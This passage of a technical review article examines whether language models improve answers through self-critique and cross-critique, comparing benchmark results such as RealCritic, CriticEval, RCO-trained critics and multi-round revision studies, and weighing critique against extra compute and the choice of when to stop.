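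The limit depends only on the ratio of b to 1 − a, the chance of spoiling a right answer. In the weak example, the limit rises from 33% to 50% if b doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, or if the chance of spoiling a right answer halves from 0.30 to 0.15. A critic that spoils fewer right answers can therefore be as useful as one that finds many more errors. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, most of the gain came from spoiling fewer right answers.

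The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which is doubtful. Xie and colleagues published results after one round and after five, so the assumption can be tested. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 30.5% at first. One round of self-critique fixed 2.5% of all programs and broke 0.9%, so a is about 0.97 and b about 0.04. The table uses rates calculated this way to predict the result after five rounds. CodeContests is a harder set of competition problems.

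| Critic | Test | First answer | After one round | Predicted after five | Actual after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.9% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 32.1% | 37.6% | 29.6% |
| CTRL | CodeContests | 7.9% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| CTRL | LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 33.2% | 42.1% | 33.4% |

The prediction is good in the first row and much too high in the other three. The errors that remain after one round are probably the harder ones. The process also stops as soon as the critic approves a program, so any wrong program it approves is never corrected.

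On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder also broke more working programs over additional rounds. The percentages are consistent with a total of 560 programs, which would mean that one round fixed 14 and broke 5, while five rounds fixed 12 and broke 17. These counts are small, but they are a reason not to forecast the effect of several rounds from the result of one.

On CodeContests, when Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a critique based on the program's test results, one round raised accuracy from 7.9% to 11.8%. CTRL reached the same accuracy without seeing any test results. When the model revised from the raw test results without a critique, accuracy rose only to 9.0%, so a good explanation of a failure was evidently more useful than the failure report alone.

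### Self-critique and cross-critique

RealCritic scores self-critique and cross-critique by whether the corrected answer is right. Tang and colleagues chose this measure because they had audited CriticBench and found many poor critiques with correct verdicts. RealCritic has five mathematics tests, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, and three multiple-choice tests that are mostly about science. Each test has 190 to 292 questions.

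For cross-critique, half of the solutions are right and half are wrong. Tang and colleagues chose difficult cases from solutions written by six open models. They took the strongest model's solution when several models got a question wrong, because its reasoning was usually more detailed. For right solutions, they preferred weaker models, which often reach the right answer through muddled steps. The critic stops at the first error it finds and corrects the solution from there.

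The table gives the average percentage of right answers over the eight tests.

| Model | Own first answer | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

The first five models, which don't reason at length before answering, scored 1.8 to 5.1 points lower when they critiqued their own answers. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 3.3 points higher, and Tang and colleagues call it a remarkable exception.

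That gain depends on two tests where o1-mini's first answers were unusually poor. It scored 68.1% on ARC, a school science test where the other models scored at least 86.7%, and 20.1% on College Math, where the others scored at least 40.1%. Self-critique raised these scores to 87.5% and 44.1%, about where the other models started. Without these two tests, self-critique lowers o1-mini's scores by an average of 2.9 points.

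But the average combines gains on some tests with large losses on others. On the other four mathematics tests, o1-mini gained between 4.8 and 12.6 points, even though its first answers on two of them, MATH and OlympiadBench, had roughly matched or beaten those of the best other models. So it may well have been able to correct its own mathematics. But it lost 23.1 points on GPQA and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM.

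The other five models also lost the most on GPQA and MMLU-STEM. On the remaining six tests, their average changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of less than 0.2. Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in subjects that need deep expertise. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B initially got about a third of the GPQA questions right. After self-critique, they got 24.2% and 22.1%, which is about as well as guessing would do on questions with four options. Poor critiques alone seem unlikely to cause such a large drop. The prompt may also be partly responsible, since it describes every question as a mathematics problem, even when the subject is science.

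Cross-critique appears to work very well on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, where correction raised the share of right answers from 50% to between 84.6% and 93.8%. On GPQA, correction lowered the share from 50% to between 26.8% and 44.7%.

However, 50% is a low standard for school arithmetic. Working alone, the five ordinary models answered between 93.4% and 96.7% of the same GSM8K questions correctly. Each scored 3.7 to 10.3 points lower when correcting another model's solution, and only o1-mini scored higher. The five would have done better to ignore the solution and start afresh, as would GPT-4 on CriticBench's mathematics questions.

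Several rounds of critique rarely helped. Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Math got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept most of its gains. In each new round, the model is asked whether it is sure that its critique is correct and told not to copy the previous one. This could push a model to abandon a right answer, so the decline may not be due only to a failure to find errors.

### Chat, summaries and instructions

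Every question in RealCritic has a single correct answer, although Tang and colleagues call their mathematics tests open-ended because the model writes an answer instead of picking one. CriticEval also includes tasks with no single correct answer. On that benchmark, models that revised using their own critiques did slightly better on the language and alignment tasks and slightly worse on mathematics and code.

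Zhou and colleagues tested critiques in mathematics, code and instruction following. Six models trained as judges critiqued answers by four Llama and Qwen models. The answering model could revise its answer up to nine times or reply that no revision was needed, and the judge then picked the best version. The table averages the published results over all judges and answering models.

| Domain | Change from first answer, in points |
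|---|---|
| Mathematics (three tests) | +0.2 |
| Code (three tests) | −1.2 |
| Instructions that a program can check (IFEval) | +0.3 |
| General requests, compared by GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval) | +1.3 |

Scores improved most on the most open-ended test, though much of that gain came from the weakest answering model, Llama-3.1-8B. The loss in code came mainly from MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, where every answering model's score fell, by about 2.5 points on average.

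Zhou and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the same judges chose from ten separate answers to each question. Revision counted as useful only if it beat both the chosen answer and the first answer. No judge passed on average, and results were worst for instruction following, with losses of up to 10%. The bar was higher there because choosing among separate answers had worked especially well.

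One problem was that the models explored few alternatives when revising. On hard competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B found a right answer somewhere in its chain of revisions 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 53% for ten separate attempts. The judges also gave too much weight to style. One question asked how many of the squares in a five-by-five grid contain the centre square. The answer is 19, but the model counted only four of the nine three-by-three squares and got 14. The judge praised the solution as concise and easy to follow, so the model had no reason to revise it. In another case, a judge criticised a correct solution for having too many steps.

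These judges had learned to evaluate answers, not to help anyone improve them. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics for that purpose, using a method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, or RCO. For each critique, the answering model writes five revisions. Another model compares each revision with the original answer, in both orders, and the critique's reward is

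critique utility = (revisions preferred + ½ × ties) ÷ all comparisons

If the judge picks the revision in six of the ten comparisons and rates two as ties, the reward is 0.7. Yu and colleagues tested the trained critics on five kinds of task, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10. In the table, the critic is Llama-3-8B, and five Llama models of various sizes wrote the answers.

| Task | First answer | Revised without a critique | Revised with untrained critic | Revised with RCO critic |
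|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 6.23 | 6.96 | 7.02 | 7.17 |
| Summarising | 6.52 | 7.46 | 7.60 | 7.74 |
| Question answering | 5.33 | 6.08 | 6.55 | 7.03 |
| Mathematics | 3.73 | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.84 |
| Code | 4.42 | 5.06 | 6.08 | 6.33 |

Answers improved on every task, but the written critique helped much less on some than on others. Rewriting the answer without a critique produced more than three-quarters of the total gain in dialogue and summarising, about half in mathematics and a third in code. The critique itself added 0.21 points in dialogue, 0.52 in mathematics and 1.27 in code. The first and last columns alone don't show this difference between dialogue and mathematics, because the total gains for the two tasks are similar.

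The critic was newer than three of the five models that wrote the answers, so in code it may sometimes have supplied a solution that the answering model couldn't have found. Chat answers may also have had less room to improve, since the first ones already scored above 6. GPT-4 may also rate rewritten replies higher simply because of their style.

The critics also helped on tests with answer keys. On the MATH competition problems, revision raised accuracy from 17.1% to 22.9% without a critique and to 32.3% with the RCO critic. The gain without outside feedback fits the two-probability model, despite the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, because the models started with few right answers that revision could make wrong.

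People also compared the critiques and the revisions on 200 answers, 40 for each kind of task. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of the untrained critic, the larger Llama-3-70B, and a version of the critic trained to write critiques that another model preferred, though the margins (wins minus losses) varied greatly.

| Compared with | Margin for critiques | Margin for revisions |
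|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3-8B | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on preferred critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | +50.5 | +19.5 |

In the first column, training on preferred critiques nearly closed the gap with RCO, but the resulting revisions were no closer to RCO's in quality than those of the other two critics. Yu and colleagues found that this training produced richer and more thorough analysis but vaguer suggestions. A benchmark that asks readers which critique they prefer could therefore reward a critic that is no more useful for fixing the answer.

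### Finding the error

Tang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tyen and colleagues in which models struggled to find reasoning errors but could correct them when told where the errors were. CriticEval's reference critiques also helped, roughly tripling the share of mathematics and code answers that models got right. Finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty for models of that period.

Reasoning models might do better, because they often go back over their work before answering. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. In one case, the planted mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried it through its reasoning and concluded that the answer was $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18.

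On school arithmetic, the R1 models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases, giving the right final answer after reasoning that had ended wrongly. They corrected the mistake openly within their reasoning in under 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases on school arithmetic and 81.9% on competition problems.

Phan and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the damaged reasoning and solving the problem again. In one test they hid the question, leaving the model only the reasoning, and in another they made the final answer begin with a phrase referring to that reasoning. Silent recovery still occurred in both. They also measured how the model's internal activity differed between recoveries and ordinary correct answers. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse.

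The models rarely recovered when the mistakes were their own. The highest recovery rate for any combination of model and test was about 11%, by the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on ordinary school arithmetic questions. Its reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the questions, and it still gave the right final answer to some of these, which made up 1.9% of all the questions.

The planted errors and the models' own errors aren't equally hard, so the result doesn't establish that models can't detect their own. A planted error is usually in a problem that the model can solve, while its own errors are concentrated in problems that it can't. A better comparison would show the model the same error twice, once in its own reasoning and once in somebody else's answer. The models tested are also small by the standards of late 2026. Still, the result is a reason not to measure self-correction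 with planted errors, since a model may recover from most of them and hardly ever from its own.

### Acting on a correct critique

Even with a perfect critique, a model still has to correct its answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this skill separately from finding flaws by having a program identify the faults. They asked 19 models to write short texts under strict rules. Some texts needed an exact number of words and had to keep certain phrases. Others needed particular words in particular places, or a set number of sentences without certain words. If a text broke a rule, the model had up to eight revisions to fix it, and after each one the program reported every remaining fault.

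The table shows how often a selection of the models succeeded, over 480 texts of each kind.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
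| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always followed exact feedback successfully, so doing so is no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models, at least on short texts. Some of the other models failed badly even though the feedback specified exactly what to change. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did much better on length than Qwen3 32B.

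The differences didn't come from better first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Some models barely acted on the feedback. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from 10 fewer words to 20 more, its median change in length was zero. Failing models often repeated one of their earlier drafts word for word.

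Most critiques of open-ended answers are much less exact than an instruction like "cut nine words". A critique such as "the ending feels rushed" leaves the writer to decide what to change. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol can make good use of a critique of a story.

Even a sound critique can fail to change the answer because of how a system is arranged. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a useful comment from a dedicated reviewer changed the solver's next answer only a third of the time, while three peers discussing a shared answer nearly always acted on such comments. To fix this, the researchers tried requiring the solver to acknowledge each comment, but that lowered its final accuracy. They also tried placing the comments directly in the text the solver was working from, which made it act on them more often, but still much less often than the peers did.

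Both arrangements still solved more problems than a single model. The single model got 57.4% of the problems right on its first submission, compared with 72.8% with a reviewer and 78.6% with peer discussion. After a failed first submission, however, the single model's second was correct 37.0% of the time, about as often as with peer discussion (37.2%) and more often than with a reviewer (32.4%). Critique therefore helped mainly before the first submission and added little after that submission had failed.

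### Critique or more computing

The reviewer system used about eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the single model, and the peers used about 13 times as many. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts rather than critique. In a fair test, the single model would get the same amount of extra computing without the critique.

In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions, critiques and revises each one four times, and then takes the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, this method reached 58.0% accuracy on 500 competition problems, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions.

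Bilal and colleagues then had the model rewrite its solutions without first writing a critique, and kept the rest of the process the same. Accuracy was 55.6%. The critique accounts for only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain, and the repeated rewriting for the rest. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critique added 1.2 points. It added slightly more on some of the other tests, but on those with only 30 or 40 problems, solving one or two more can change the score by several points.

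More recent models show the same problem. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026), one model critiqued another's reasoning step by step, for up to four rounds. The table gives the best result for each pair on GPQA and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students.

| Critic and solver | Test | Solver alone | Best with critique |
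|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high and low effort | GPQA | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| GLM-5.1 and Nemotron-3-Super | GPQA | 79.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, high and low effort | AIME | 26.7% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.1 and Nemotron-3-Super | AIME | 90.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B | AIME | 11.7% | 70.0% |

The largest gain, GPT-5.4 Nano's rise from 26.7% to 90.0%, is the least convincing. Taking the most common of five answers, without any critique, gave 88.9%. Such a vote can be right only if at least one of the five answers is right. A model that is right 26.7% of the time would give at least one right answer in five tries on at most 79% of the problems (1 − 0.733⁵). The 26.7% therefore probably understates what the model could do under the conditions of the other tests, although chance plays a part with so few problems.

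Chen argues that critique helps most when the critic is much stronger than the solver. The pair of Gemma and GPT-OSS fits this claim, but GPT-5.4 Nano had the largest gain of all, and its critic scored no higher than it did. Nemotron, a strong solver, lost at least 10 points on AIME and 18 on GPQA after critique, although its critic had the higher score on both tests.

When the critic commented only on the outcome and not on each step, GPT-5.4's score on GPQA fell to 86.4%, below its score without a critic. On programming problems, step-by-step critique beat both voting and outcome-only critique for GPT-5.4 Mini, but the pairs of open models did worse than the solver alone. Chen suggests that written critiques are a poor guide to errors that appear only when a program runs, which is consistent with Qwen2.5-Coder benefiting from test results. All the critique results come from single runs.

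### Knowing when to stop

The number of critique rounds made a large difference to scores, and no number was best for every pair. GPT-5.4 scored 87.9% on GPQA with one round, 94.4% with two, 93.9% with three and 94.9% with four. Testing only one round would have made critique look harmful. Nemotron reached 80.0% on AIME after two rounds and fell back to 70.0% after three. Bilal and colleagues found no steady pattern either. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B got 45.0% of one set of problems right after two rounds, 35.0% after three and 42.5% after four.

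The table of Chen's results shows the best round for each pair, which is known only after the answers are marked. A developer has to choose the number of rounds in advance and would often get a lower score. This matters for GPT-5.4's small gain on GPQA, where 2.1 points is about four of the 198 questions.

Stopping when the critic approves the answer avoids fixing the number of rounds in advance, but the result then depends on the critic's verdict. Approving a wrong answer leaves it unfixed, and rejecting a right one may lead the solver to replace it with a wrong one. For code, a test suite can often determine when to stop. Summaries and stories have no such test, so it may be best to keep the earlier drafts and choose among them at the end. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the judge most often chose the first version.
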